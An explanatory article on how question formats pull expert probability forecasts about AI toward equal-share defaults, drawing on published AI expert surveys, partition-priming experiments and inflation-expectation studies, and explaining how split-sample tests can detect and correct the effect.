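# How question formats pull expert probability forecasts about AI toward default answers, and how to correct for it

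## What a reported probability is and how a question's format can move it

A subjective probability is a number between 0 and 100 percent that expresses how likely a person thinks an event is. Governments, companies and researchers collect these numbers from experts when past data cannot settle a question. Many questions about artificial intelligence are of this kind, such as when AI systems will be able to do a certain job, how much they will help criminals break into computer networks, and whether they will cause a catastrophe. Survey designers often either ask for a single probability that something will happen or list several outcomes and have each expert divide 100 percent among them.

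Psychologists and economists have found, mostly in experiments outside AI, that a question's format changes the probabilities people report. Estimates for a yes-or-no event tend to drift toward 50 percent. When people divide 100 percent among several outcomes, their answers tend to drift toward equal shares, which are 25 percent each for four outcomes and 10 percent each for ten. If AI experts respond the same way, a published forecast reflects both their opinion and the question's format, and recovering the opinion requires estimating how much the format moved the answer.

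### Beliefs, reports and the step between them

The *latent belief* is the probability a person would state if the question's format had no influence. The *report* is the probability the person writes down. A *reporting mapping* is the rule that turns a latent belief into a report. An analyst sees only reports, so they must assume or estimate the mapping and infer the latent belief. *Recovery* means using the mapping in reverse to estimate latent beliefs from reports.

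Taking survey answers at face value also assumes that the reported probability equals the belief. Economists usually justify that assumption by paying participants under a formula that rewards honest answers most. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, used such payments and still found that answers changed with the format, which can happen even when everyone answers honestly. In one of his experiments, people judged their chance of ranking first in a randomly composed group of four. Participants who considered only "first" against "not first" gave an average of 38 percent, while those who spread 100 percent over all four ranks gave first place an average of 22 percent. The true average chance is 25 percent, so only the two-way question would lead a researcher to call these people overconfident.

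A latent belief can also be wrong. If an expert badly overrates the speed of AI progress, their latent belief is too high, and a perfect recovery would return that same mistaken number, because recovery aims only to learn what experts think.

Some respondents may have no settled belief to recover. In *Do People Have Economic Expectations?*, Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) ask how far people hold economic expectations at all, given that their answers about the economy are often fragile, context-dependent and only weakly linked to their decisions. The same doubt applies to AI surveys, though more to some questions than others. A researcher who has argued about AI timelines for years probably already has a number in mind. The same researcher may form a number for wages in 2060 only when asked, partly under the influence of the format, in which case "the answer without the format" is at best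 a useful fiction.

### Will Sunday be the hottest day?

A *partition* is the set of outcomes a question lists, which must be exclusive (no two can happen together) and exhaustive (one of them must happen). A yes-or-no question has a partition of two outcomes, even though the respondent gives only one probability. A *forced split* is a question that makes respondents divide 100 percent among the listed outcomes.

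*Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) provides the standard everyday illustration. Some participants judged the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, which suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter or that it will not. Others judged the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day. Both wordings describe the same event, and someone who has not seen a weather forecast has little reason to favor any day, so they should answer about 14 percent, or 1/7, to either. Instead, judgments leaned toward 1/2 under the first wording and toward 1/7 under the second.

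They explained the result by proposing that people start from an *ignorance prior*, which gives each listed outcome an equal probability, and then adjust for what they know. The question's *default* is the corresponding answer, the one its format pulls people toward. It is 1/n for each of n listed outcomes, so 50 percent for a yes-or-no question. Reports show *partition dependence* when the probability people give for an event changes only because the list of other outcomes has changed.

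Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated the Sunday question with 603 Americans as part of a larger replication and found the same effect, but weaker. The median answer was 23.75 percent under the two-way wording and 15 percent under the seven-way wording. Under the two-way wording, only 19 percent of participants answered within five points of 50 percent, while 34 percent answered within five points of 1/7, so many people evidently thought of the seven days without prompting. Under the seven-way wording, 11 percent answered near 50 percent and 48 percent answered near 1/7.

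So a question's wording makes one partition more likely to come to mind but does not impose it, which is why the default and the ignorance prior need separate names. The default follows from the question, and it matches the respondent's ignorance prior only if the respondent adopts the partition that the question suggests. The default for "Will this milestone happen by 2035?" is 50 percent, but an AI expert who reads the question may be thinking about a list of decades instead.

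A forced split lists the outcomes, which leaves people less room to partition the possibilities in their own way. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) gives an example using the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Suppose one group divides 100 percent between two outcomes, the index ending the year below 7,000 or above 7,000. A second group gets three outcomes because the lower range is split at 6,500. "Above 7,000" means the same thing to both groups, but its default falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and past experiments suggest that its reported probability will fall too. The combined default for "below 7,000" rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because that range now covers two of the three outcomes.

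### Starting from equal shares and stopping short

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) gives the leading account of how the pull arises. A person starts by assigning every listed outcome the same probability, then adjusts these numbers for differences in likelihood, but not far enough. The reported probability ends up between the equal-probability default and the person's latent belief.

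Suppose an expert's latent belief in some event is 10 percent, and the expert always moves three quarters of the way from the default to the belief. A yes-or-no question has a default of 50 percent, so the expert reports 20 percent. A forced split among five outcomes has a default of 20 percent, so the expert reports 12.5 percent. If the latent belief is instead 35 percent, the yes-or-no report is too high, at about 39 percent, and the five-way report is too low, at about 31 percent. The pull raises reports when the belief is below the default and lowers them when it is above.

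The three quarters in this example is the *pull parameter*, written λ (lambda), which is the weight on the latent belief. At λ = 1 there is no pull and the report equals the belief, while at λ = 0 the report equals the default whatever the person thinks. A higher λ therefore means a weaker pull. Some authors use the opposite convention, including Zihlmann, whose parameter α is the weight on the default. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) blends belief and default with a straight weighted sum, like the example above. Suleymanov's rule blends them on a nonlinear scale, so it gives different values between the two endpoints.

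This arithmetic does not depend on the psychological explanation being right, and there are competing explanations. Suleymanov suggests that people may know their own belief well enough but prefer to stay noncommittal, so they hedge toward an even spread. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, propose that a person who cannot work a problem out precisely gets only a rough internal estimate, and sensibly gives it less weight relative to some intermediate starting answer. They point out that this fits the older idea of anchoring and adjustment, but that random guessing would produce much the same averages. If people sometimes think the problem through and sometimes pick a number almost blindly, the group mean drifts toward the middle even though no individual has adjusted too little. A correction that recovers the group's average belief could then be wrong for nearly every individual.

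*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in a single direction away from an anchor. This challenges adjustment as an explanation of the pull, but the two Sunday medians still differ, whatever the cause. It seems safest to read λ as a measure of how far reports are from beliefs, without assuming a particular mental process.

### Four things that resemble the pull

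Equal probabilities can be a person's honest opinion when they know nothing about the outcomes. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* starts from the old principle of insufficient reason, under which someone who knows nothing about K exclusive events should give each a probability of 1/K. A 50 percent answer may also mean that the person doesn't know. In a column titled *Cognitive uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber recall that in April 2011 intelligence officers gave Barack Obama estimates from 30 to 95 percent that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Obama replied that it was 50:50, a flip of the coin, which Enke and Graeber read as "I don't know."

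A person who truly thinks all seven days are equally likely will say 14 percent under both Sunday wordings. If the number changes with the wording, the format accounts for at least part of it. One answer to one format therefore can't distinguish a real belief in equal chances from the format's pull. Letting people express ignorance as a range doesn't solve the problem either. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that the lower and upper probabilities people gave also depended on the partition.

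People usually round their probabilities, writing 15 percent instead of 14.3, and they may round 47 to 50. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five moves an answer by at most 2.5 points, and sometimes away from the default, so it could not on its own produce the gap of almost nine points between the Sunday medians. Coarse rounding is harder to rule out. A respondent who thinks only in terms of 0, 50 and 100 will report a belief of 30 percent as 50, as a strong pull toward 50 would. But that respondent will also report a belief of 20 percent as 0, which a pull toward 50 never does. Rounding also makes it harder to count how many people gave the default answer. Fox and Rottenstreich counted both 0.14 and 0.15 as answers of 1/7 on the Sunday question, and Ding and Feldman accepted any answer within five points.

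If a survey states that some forecasters put a risk at 5 percent and then asks for the respondent's own estimate, the quoted figure may pull answers toward 5 percent, an effect called anchoring. The default comes instead from the number of outcomes, so a yes-or-no question has a default of 50 percent even if it quotes no figure. The psychology may well be similar, but the remedies differ, because deleting the quoted figure removes the anchor and leaves the default unchanged. To tell the two effects apart, a researcher can vary the figure and the outcomes one at a time.

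Adding an outcome to a question can change what the other outcomes mean. A question about the long-run effects of AI might offer "good," "neutral" and "bad," and a second version might add "extremely bad." "Bad" includes catastrophe only in the first version, so a lower probability for it in the second is correct. The pull of the default would show up more clearly in the forecast for "good," because its meaning stays the same while its default drops from 33 to 25 percent.

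A longer list can also change people's beliefs by reminding them of possibilities they had overlooked. Correcting their answers back toward those from the shorter list would then discard real thinking. In connection with fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail, Fox and Clemen considered rival explanations including vague categories, the tendency for listed items to come to mind more easily, and participants' guesses about what the researcher wants. They concluded that these could not fully account for partition dependence. These explanations may still account for part of it, and perhaps a larger part for vague outcomes such as "bad" than for days of the week.

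### Why forecasts about AI may be exposed

Fox and Clemen found that the pull toward default answers weakens as people know more about the subject, and Enke and Graeber found that answers move further toward the middle when a problem is harder. Forecasts about AI seem to involve hard problems that people know little about, at least when they concern distant or unprecedented events, so both effects are probably strong there.

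One reason is the shortage of past cases. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) could draw on threat intelligence, historical case studies and expert review to estimate the risk from attacks that involve little or no AI. For the extra risk that AI adds, it used AI systems' scores on hacking benchmarks and a Delphi study, in which experts answer over several rounds and can revise their answers. When there are few past cases, estimates depend more on expert judgment, and experts have less evidence to move them away from a starting point that gives each option an equal share of the probability.

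Feedback on AI forecasts is also slow, whereas a weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts judged the harms that 24 AI risks would cause over the following five years, so nobody can fully score those judgments before about 2030. People who rarely see their forecasts scored presumably have little chance to notice that they stay too close to the middle, though this is common-sense reasoning and not an experimental result.

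Then there is the choice of outcomes. A week has seven days whoever writes the question. The future of AI has no natural number of outcomes, and the author of a survey can describe it in three categories or in six, with one line for disaster or with two. Each choice sets a different default for the outcomes that matter most. (Noetel's 24 risks are not a partition, because several can occur together, and they do not share a default of 1/24.)

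AI experts know their field, so the pull toward default answers may be weaker when they forecast something like next year's systems. But expertise does not fully protect against it. Fox and Clemen saw the pull even among leading specialists in decision analysis, whose work includes eliciting probabilities from others. The affected groups Suleymanov lists include professional forecasters, options traders, medical professionals, attorneys and auto mechanics, but not AI researchers.

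The case for a pull in AI surveys therefore rests on analogy, which is a reason to test for a pull but doesn't show that one exists. The natural check is a *split-sample test*, which gives each random half of a sample a different format of the same question. If AI experts have firm views and report them accurately, the two halves should give the same probability, apart from chance differences.

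## Finding the default in an AI survey question

A split-sample test can reveal a pull toward a default only if its two formats have different defaults, so an analyst needs to know each question's default before comparing answers. The analyst can usually find it in a few minutes by reading the questionnaire. The questionnaire is a better source than the published results because a results table may not show how many outcomes respondents saw or whether their answers had to total 100 percent.

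### Reading the questionnaire

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 170 experts in 2012 and 2013. Their web page had four main questions about AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, but only one was a forced split.

In one question, respondents could tick several of 17 research approaches as likely to contribute most to human-level AI. They gave no probabilities, so there is no default. In another, they gave the years by which the chance of human-level AI would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. Their answers were years, so 1/n does not apply there either. Respondents also estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of human-level AI, and within 30 years. This question has two blanks, but they are not a partition, since anything that happens within two years also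 happens within 30. Each blank is a yes-or-no question with a default of 50 percent.

The last question listed five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. Respondents chose a probability for each while the page showed a running total, in green if it came to 100 percent and in red otherwise. This format forces a split among five outcomes, so the default for each is 20 percent.

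A list of five answers is not always a forced split. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 299 researchers considered an argument that AI could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. They rated the chance that it was broadly correct by picking one of five ranges, from "quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "quite likely (81-100%)." The shares of respondents who picked each range were 23, 24, 24, 20 and 9 percent. These shares resemble a forced split close to its default, but no respondent divided probability among the ranges. The argument is either broadly correct or it isn't, so the default is 50 percent.

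A reader can identify the default by checking whether the answers must add to a fixed total. In 2022, AI Impacts asked about the same five long-run effects, giving respondents five blanks and telling them to make the probabilities add to 100 percent. The survey software in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) enforced the total. Without such a rule, a respondent can enter five numbers that total 130 percent, and each blank probably works more like a separate yes-or-no question.

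One survey can also contain many forced splits. In Noetel's survey, the severity levels for each of the 24 AI risks form a partition, though the risks themselves do not. A heatmap from the research group MIT FutureTech shows how experts divided 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The default for each level is therefore 20 points. A pull toward that default would raise the reported chance of catastrophic harm wherever experts put it below 20 percent. It would also make the 24 risks look more alike than the experts think they are.

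### Grouping the outcomes differently

Counting the five long-run effects gives a default of 20 percent each, but the Sunday question showed that people can divide the possibilities differently. Someone might first think "good, neutral or bad," give each a third, and then halve the good and bad shares. Their ignorance prior would be 33 percent for neutral and 17 percent for each of the other four effects. Someone who mostly worries about extinction might ask only whether it will happen, and start from 50 percent. An analyst should record 20 percent as the default and note these alternatives beside it, because each would pull forecasts toward a different number.

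The survey's author can also regroup the outcomes, for example by merging "on balance good" and "extremely good" into a single "good." The meaning of "on balance bad" stays the same, but its default rises from 20 to 25 percent. If an expert's latent belief in "on balance bad" is 10 percent and the pull parameter is three quarters, as in the earlier example, the expert's report rises from 12.5 to 13.75 percent, a change that a small survey would not detect. The default for good outcomes falls further, from 40 to 25 percent. An expert who believes a good outcome has a 60 percent probability would report a total of 55 percent with two good options and about 51 percent with one. A test of this merger should therefore look mainly at the total for good outcomes, where the shift is three times as large.

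Headline figures often combine outcomes that respondents rated separately, so the defaults for those outcomes have to be added too. Müller and Bostrom's abstract puts the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three, based on average answers of 13 and 18 percent. The question offered five outcomes, so each has a default of 20 percent and the two together have a default of 40 percent. If the format pulled the combined figure toward 40 percent, it made the experts look more worried than they were.

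The adjustment matters even more for a recent survey of economists. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked for the probability of each of three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. With three scenarios, the default for each is 33.3 percent.

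The survey's first key finding is that most respondents expect significant progress, with the average economist giving 61.4 percent to "moderate or rapid." Those are two of the three scenarios, so their combined default is 66.7 percent, which is what an economist with no opinion would give by splitting the total evenly. The real average is slightly lower than that. The finding may still be right about what economists believe, but the fact that 61.4 is more than half isn't enough to support it.

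Respondents may also not see the three scenarios as exhaustive. Karger and colleagues told them to choose whichever scenario fit best on balance, so a world in which AI hardly improves has to count as "slow." A respondent who thinks of a stall as a separate possibility has four outcomes in mind but only three options for them.

In *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) grouped the possible scenarios in a way that may have mattered a great deal. In August 2020 they asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, and to say how it had probably happened. The 75 respondents gave probabilities for five named scenarios and a sixth option, "other scenarios," so the default is 1/6, or about 17 percent.

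Three of the named scenarios involve AI systems with the wrong goals: a single superintelligence that takes over, many AIs that seek influence, and AIs that pursue whatever is easy to measure. The other two are war and deliberate misuse. Because wrong goals take up three of the six lines, their combined default is 50 percent, and the median respondent's total for them was also 50 percent. If the survey had combined the three scenarios into one line, the default would have been 25 percent. We can't tell from the survey whether the answer would have fallen too, but anyone who quotes the 50 percent should know that it is a total for three of the six lines.

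### Setting the answers beside the defaults

The question about long-run effects is the best-documented forced split in AI forecasting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023, the second of which received 2,704 answers to this question. Zhang and colleagues collected 373 answers in 2019. The table compares these results with Müller and Bostrom's from 2012–13, in percent.

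| Outcome | Default | 2012–13 mean | 2019 median | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20 | 24 | 20 | 10 | 23 |
| On balance good | 20 | 28 | 27 | 25 | 29 |
| More or less neutral | 20 | 17 | 16 | 20 | 21 |
| On balance bad | 20 | 13 | 10 | 15 | 18 |
| Extremely bad | 20 | 18 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 100 |

The columns are only roughly comparable. Müller and Bostrom asked about AI that can do the work of most professions, while the 2023 survey asked about AI that does every task better and more cheaply than people. Müller and Bostrom also equated "extremely bad" with existential catastrophe, whereas the later surveys gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome.

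The means are fairly close to equal shares but lean toward the good outcomes. No outcome's mean is more than eight points from its default in 2012–13, or more than 11 points in 2023. Zhang and colleagues turned each person's five probabilities into a score between +2 (certain of an extremely good effect) and −2 (certain of an extremely bad one). Equal shares would score zero, and the median respondent scored 0.59. A pull toward equal shares would bring this score closer to zero, so the researchers may have been more optimistic than they appeared.

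Müller and Bostrom's subgroups answered the same form quite differently, so the format doesn't determine the answer. Participants from a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave each outcome between 17 and 24 percent, within four points of the default. The group drawn from the 100 most-cited AI authors gave 40 percent to "on balance good" and 8 percent to "extremely bad." The contrast fits Fox and Clemen's finding that the pull toward the default weakens with knowledge, because most of the conference participants did no technical work. It would fit equally well if they saw the future as more open, or if they disagreed with one another in ways that cancelled out.

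In the last row, the means total 100 percent because each respondent's answers do. The medians don't have to, because the middle respondent for one outcome is usually a different person from the middle respondent for another. For example, if three people each give 80 percent to a different one of three outcomes and 10 percent to each of the other two, every outcome receives 80, 10 and 10. Each outcome's median is then 10, so the medians total 30. Each mean is 33.3, which happens to be the default.

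In real surveys, the gap between the mean and the median arises because a minority of respondents give very high probabilities to outcomes that most consider unlikely. In 2023, "extremely good" had a median of 10 percent and a mean of 23 percent, so the median was ten points below the 20 percent default and the mean was three points above it. Adding medians can also mislead. In Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's data, the three scenarios about AI with the wrong goals had medians of at most 12.5 percent each, which add up to no more than 37.5 percent, but the median for their combined probability was 50 percent.

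Multiplying the medians by 100/75 makes them total 100, but may produce a set of shares that no respondent gave. Means are easier to compare with defaults, since both total 100. But a few extreme answers affect means more than medians, so it is better to publish both means and medians, as AI Impacts did. Zhang and colleagues' means for 2019 were 18 percent for neutral, 16 for bad and 7 for extremely bad. That leaves about 59 percent for the two good outcomes, compared with a combined default of 40.

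In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists gave an average of 38.6 percent to slow progress, 47.4 percent to moderate and 14.0 percent to rapid. The general public gave 40.8, 41.0 and 18.1 percent. The economists' figures differ from the default of equal shares by about 13 percentage points on average, and the public's by about 10. As before, this difference would fit a weaker pull among people who know more, but it could also arise because people who know less about AI should be less sure how fast it will improve. Both groups departed furthest from equal shares on the rapid scenario, which they rated least likely despite any pull from the format.

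By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a long scale. It reports how a panel of experts rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The experts gave an average of 35 percent to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, gave 34, 23 and 8.5 percent.

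SuperDataScience's *Odds of AGI by 2040?*, a podcast episode about the panel, describes this as a ten-point scale. If the question listed all ten levels, the default was 10 percent for each, and the experts gave level 8 three and a half times that. Equal shares would put the average rating at 5.5, but experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 averaged 7.86 in the earlier survey and 8.06 nine months later. The default presumably stayed the same, so it can't by itself explain the rise.

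The format may have influenced these answers even though they are far from equal shares. With ten outcomes and a pull parameter of three quarters, a report of 35 percent would come from a latent belief of about 43 percent, so the pull would have lowered the peak but left it visible. Probably few experts seriously considered the bottom of the scale for AI, either. An expert who thought only about levels 7 to 10 would start from 25 percent each, and 35, 24 and 11 percent are not so far from that.

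### Near-even averages can hide strong opinions

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's results look at first like a clear case of people defaulting to equal shares. The five named scenarios had means between 15 and 18 percent, close to the default of about 17 percent, and "other scenarios" had a mean of 25 percent.

The individual answers were far from even. Almost everyone (96 percent) gave 10 percent or less to at least one scenario, and 64 percent did so for at least three. Every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one respondent. The average distance between a person's answer and the group's mean ranged from 9 to 18 points across the scenarios. It would be zero if everyone had given equal shares, and about 28 points if the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different scenario. The actual answers were roughly halfway between these extremes. The averages were nearly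 even mostly because the researchers disagreed about which scenario was likely, as in the example of the three people.

Another reason not to rely on the 17 percent default here is that the list of scenarios is a less reliable partition than the five long-run effects. If the lowest of the five means is 15 percent and the highest is 18, all six means total at least 103 percent. Rounding could account for that, or some people's answers may not have totaled 100. In a reply to readers, the researchers acknowledged problems with the scenarios being mutually exclusive, so a respondent could reasonably have counted the same catastrophe under two headings.

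The 2023 answers on long-run effects also vary widely. Grace and colleagues found that 38 percent of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, while about 42 percent gave it less than 5 percent. Nearly two thirds put some probability on both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome. In the 2019 survey, 11 percent of respondents put all their probability on the two good outcomes, leaving the other three at zero. Simple averaging toward equal shares would have put some probability on all five outcomes, so it can't explain those respondents' answers.

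The uneven individual answers rule out the possibility that the average was near even because respondents had no view and divided the total equally. But their answers could still have been pulled toward the default. A person who believes a scenario is 90 percent likely and reports 72 percent has moved a long way toward the default but still looks opinionated.

### What nearness to equal shares can show

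Under the straight weighted sum, different pairs of λ and latent belief can produce the same report. The 2023 mean of 18 percent for "on balance bad" could come from researchers who believed 18 percent and felt no pull, who believed 16 percent with a λ of 0.5, or who believed 10 percent with a λ of 0.2. Surveying more people in the same format doesn't separate honest uncertainty from a strong pull, because it only measures that mean more precisely.

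The five-way question is especially hard to interpret because its default, 20 percent, is also a round number that people tend to write. In the 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues list the median answers of seven overlapping subgroups, including academics, people in industry and researchers educated in Asia and North America. The median for "more or less neutral" was exactly 20 percent in all seven. The default may have pulled answers toward 20 percent, or people with beliefs anywhere from 15 to 25 percent may have rounded to the nearest ten. A three-way question makes the default easier to detect, since few people would write 33 percent unless they had divided by three, though they might have done so because they believed the three outcomes were equally likely.

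Analysts can learn more about the strength of the pull from answers far from the default. With five outcomes and a λ of three quarters, someone who considers an outcome impossible would still report 5 percent for it. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, at least half the respondents gave 2 percent or less to "extremely bad," so under this rule the pull on their answers to that outcome must have been weaker than a λ of three quarters implies. The pull on the other respondents' answers could still have been that strong or stronger.

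The 2023 survey allows a rough comparison. Besides the five-way question, Grace and colleagues asked most respondents directly for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, using one of three wordings. These yes-or-no questions have a default of 50 percent. Their mean answers ranged from 14 to 19 percent, compared with 9 percent for "extremely bad" in the five-way question. The medians differed less, at 5 or 10 percent compared with 5. A pull toward the higher default would raise answers in this way. But the direct questions also cover disempowerment, and they don't include the assumption that human-level AI will exist. Because the event and the format both changed, the comparison is only weak evidence of a pull.

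Near-even answers are therefore a reason to run a test, but they can't replace one. Researchers have not yet run that test on the question about AI's long-run effects. They asked it in 2012–13, 2016, 2019, 2022 and 2023, and kept the same five outcomes each time to track changes in opinion, so the default was always 20 percent. Giving half of the next sample a four-outcome version would vary the default for the first time, while the other half's answers would continue the series.

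## Testing whether the format moved the answers

A split-sample test randomly assigns each person to one of two question formats. With enough people, the two groups hold about the same beliefs on average, so any sizable difference between their answers must come from the format. The test works even when nobody knows the right answer, as with most forecasts about AI, and the analyst doesn't know what anyone really believes.

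### What a pull toward the default predicts

Under the straight weighted sum,

report = λ × latent belief + (1 − λ) × default.

If both groups have the same average latent belief and the same λ, subtracting one group's average report from the other's removes the belief:

difference in reports = (1 − λ) × difference in defaults.

If λ is 0.75, the reports from two formats should differ by a quarter of the gap between the formats' defaults. The default is 50 percent for a yes-or-no question and 20 percent for a five-way forced split, so their reports should differ by 7.5 points, whether the group thinks the event has a 10 or a 35 percent chance. The two medians that Ding and Feldman found for the Sunday question were 8.75 points apart, and the defaults are about 36 points apart, which implies a λ of about 0.75.

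If forecasts are pulled toward the default of 1/n, where n is the number of listed outcomes, then reports for the same event should rise or fall with 1/n as n changes, and a larger change in the default should move them further. A difference in the opposite direction counts against the pull. If two formats have the same default but get different answers, something other than the default must be causing the difference.

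Small samples can easily miss the effect. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible given how much experts disagree about AI. A researcher would then need about 600 people in each half of the sample to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a four-point shift. Many surveys of AI experts have fewer than 600 respondents in total, so finding no significant difference in one of them wouldn't show that the format had no effect.

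### Job candidates, real bets and decision analysts

Fox and Clemen looked for this signature in five studies. In the first two, they found it both for separate events and for continuous quantities, such as a price, that a researcher has to divide into ranges. In the third and fourth, they found that it weakened as people knew more about the subject, and in the fifth they tested the decision analysts.

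Of these groups, the decision analysts are the closest to AI experts, but they specialize in elicitation, in which AI researchers usually have no training. AI researchers do have knowledge of the subject, which reduced the pull in the third and fourth studies. That is mildly encouraging for questions about next year's models, but less so for questions about society in 2100, which it's unclear anyone knows much about.

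Fox and Rottenstreich's earlier experiments were small. Ding and Feldman report that the four they chose to repeat had between 42 and 144 participants each. One of these experiments tested an alternative explanation. On the Sunday question, the wording that suggests many outcomes also has the lower default, so perhaps such wording simply makes people give lower numbers. The researchers wrote a question in which the event covered most of the suggested outcomes, which put the many-outcome default above 50 percent. The average answer was higher under the many-outcome wording, at 72 percent compared with 61, though the medians were almost the same (71 and 69). The share of people who gave exactly the many-outcome default was also higher under that wording, at 55 percent compared with 23.

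In another experiment, participants read an excerpt from a letter of recommendation and judged the candidate's chance of getting the job. The median estimate was 40 percent under the two-way wording and 23 percent under the wording that brought the other candidates to mind, so having some relevant information didn't remove the effect. In a final experiment, participants chose between two options, with real rewards for some of them. When the wording gave the riskier option a default of one half, 23 percent chose it, compared with 11 percent when the default was lower.

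Ding and Feldman registered their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. They again found partition dependence for two of the three questions in the first experiment, the question with the reversed defaults, and the job candidate question, though the effects were weaker than in the original. They found no consistent support for the remaining question or for the choice between options. They calculated that reliably detecting the original effect on choices takes 508 people, and the original experiment had 144. The evidence is therefore fairly good that the pull affects the probabilities people state, but much weaker that it affects their choices. The effect on stated probabilities is the one that matters for AI surveys, because those are what the surveys collect.

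### Inflation surveys

Central banks ask thousands of households to divide 100 percent among ranges of future inflation. This resembles an AI survey more closely than the Sunday question does, because people must split a fixed total across uncertain outcomes in a format that someone designed. In *Measuring Inflation Expectations*, Becker, Duersch and Eife (2023) gave each of 1,301 Americans one of 13 versions of the question in December 2021. The standard version, from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, has ten ranges, from deflation of 12 percent or more to inflation of 12 percent or more. Germany's central bank then tried three of the versions on 4,094 people in June 2022.

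Some versions split or merged ranges in the middle of the scale and changed nothing else. The table compares them with the standard version. The last column shows λ under the straight weighted sum, which is 1 minus the ratio of the change in the reported probability to the change in the default.

| Sample and inflation rates | Ranges covering them | Default (%) | Mean reported probability (%) | Implied λ |
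|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, −2 to 2% | 2 of 10 → 4 of 12 | 20 → 33 | 13.0 → 17.3 | 0.68 |
| US, −2 to 2% | 2 of 10 → 6 of 14 | 20 → 43 | 13.0 → 20.2 | 0.68 |
| US, −4 to 4% | 4 of 10 → 2 of 8 | 40 → 25 | 34.5 → 26.6 | 0.47 |
| US, −8 to 8% | 6 of 10 → 2 of 6 | 60 → 33 | 68.5 → 58.9 | 0.64 |
| Germany, −2 to 2% | 2 of 10 → 6 of 14 | 20 → 43 | 5.7 → 8.8 | 0.86 |

In every row, reports moved in the same direction as the default, up when the researchers added ranges and down when they merged ranges. The first row is the least certain because its difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. The Sunday medians imply a one-quarter weight on the default, and the pull in the US sample was slightly stronger than that.

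Other versions kept ten ranges but moved the whole scale up or down, which changed how many ranges described deflation and therefore its default probability. At defaults of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent, the average reported probability of deflation was 3, 6, 9, 18 and 36 percent. A straight weighted sum correctly predicts an increase at every step, but it predicts equal increases, and the later ones were larger. The German row in the table suggests the same problem. Its λ is well above the American one, yet adding the extra ranges raised the reported probability by about 55 percent in both countries. The pull may work on proportions more than on percentage points, which matters when choosing a model of it.

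Becker and colleagues give two possible explanations for their results. People may be biased toward giving each range a similar share of the probability, which fits the finding that they used about five ranges on average whether the ranges were narrow or wide. Or people may be learning from the form. A respondent who sees a central bank's scale centered on 12 percent could sensibly conclude that the bank considers 12 percent plausible, and revise their belief.

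Two findings help to choose between these readings. After the forced split, everyone gave a single best estimate of inflation, and moving the scale had no significant effect on those estimates at the 5 percent level. If people had learned something about inflation from the scale, their best estimates should have moved too. In favor of learning, the researchers point out that the scale's effect was lopsided. Moving it down by 12 points lowered the mean forecast by 5.9 points, while moving it up by 12 raised the forecast by only 2.7. People who already expected inflation might well learn less from a scale showing high inflation. But the lowest scale had only one open-ended range for all positive inflation, so anyone who expected prices to rise had to put everything there, and the calculated mean then depended heavily on the value the researchers assumed for that range. When they moved the scale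 by only four points, the effects were nearly equal, at −1.25 and +1.03. To that extent, the bias reading seems stronger, though some respondents may have both learned from the scale and been biased by it.

AI surveys face the same ambiguity. If a questionnaire from a respected institute devotes two of its five lines to disaster, a respondent may take that as a sign that informed people worry about disaster. A split-sample test would detect the effect but wouldn't show whether the respondent's belief had changed or only their report. Asking everyone for a best estimate afterward, in the same format, would help distinguish the two.

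Becker and colleagues also expected that educated and financially literate people, and those who knew the central bank's inflation target, would be less affected. They found little evidence of this, which seems to conflict with Fox and Clemen's finding about knowledge. The two results may be compatible, because a three-question test of financial literacy doesn't measure how much someone knows about next year's inflation, and with about 100 people per version the American experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a technical education protects AI researchers.

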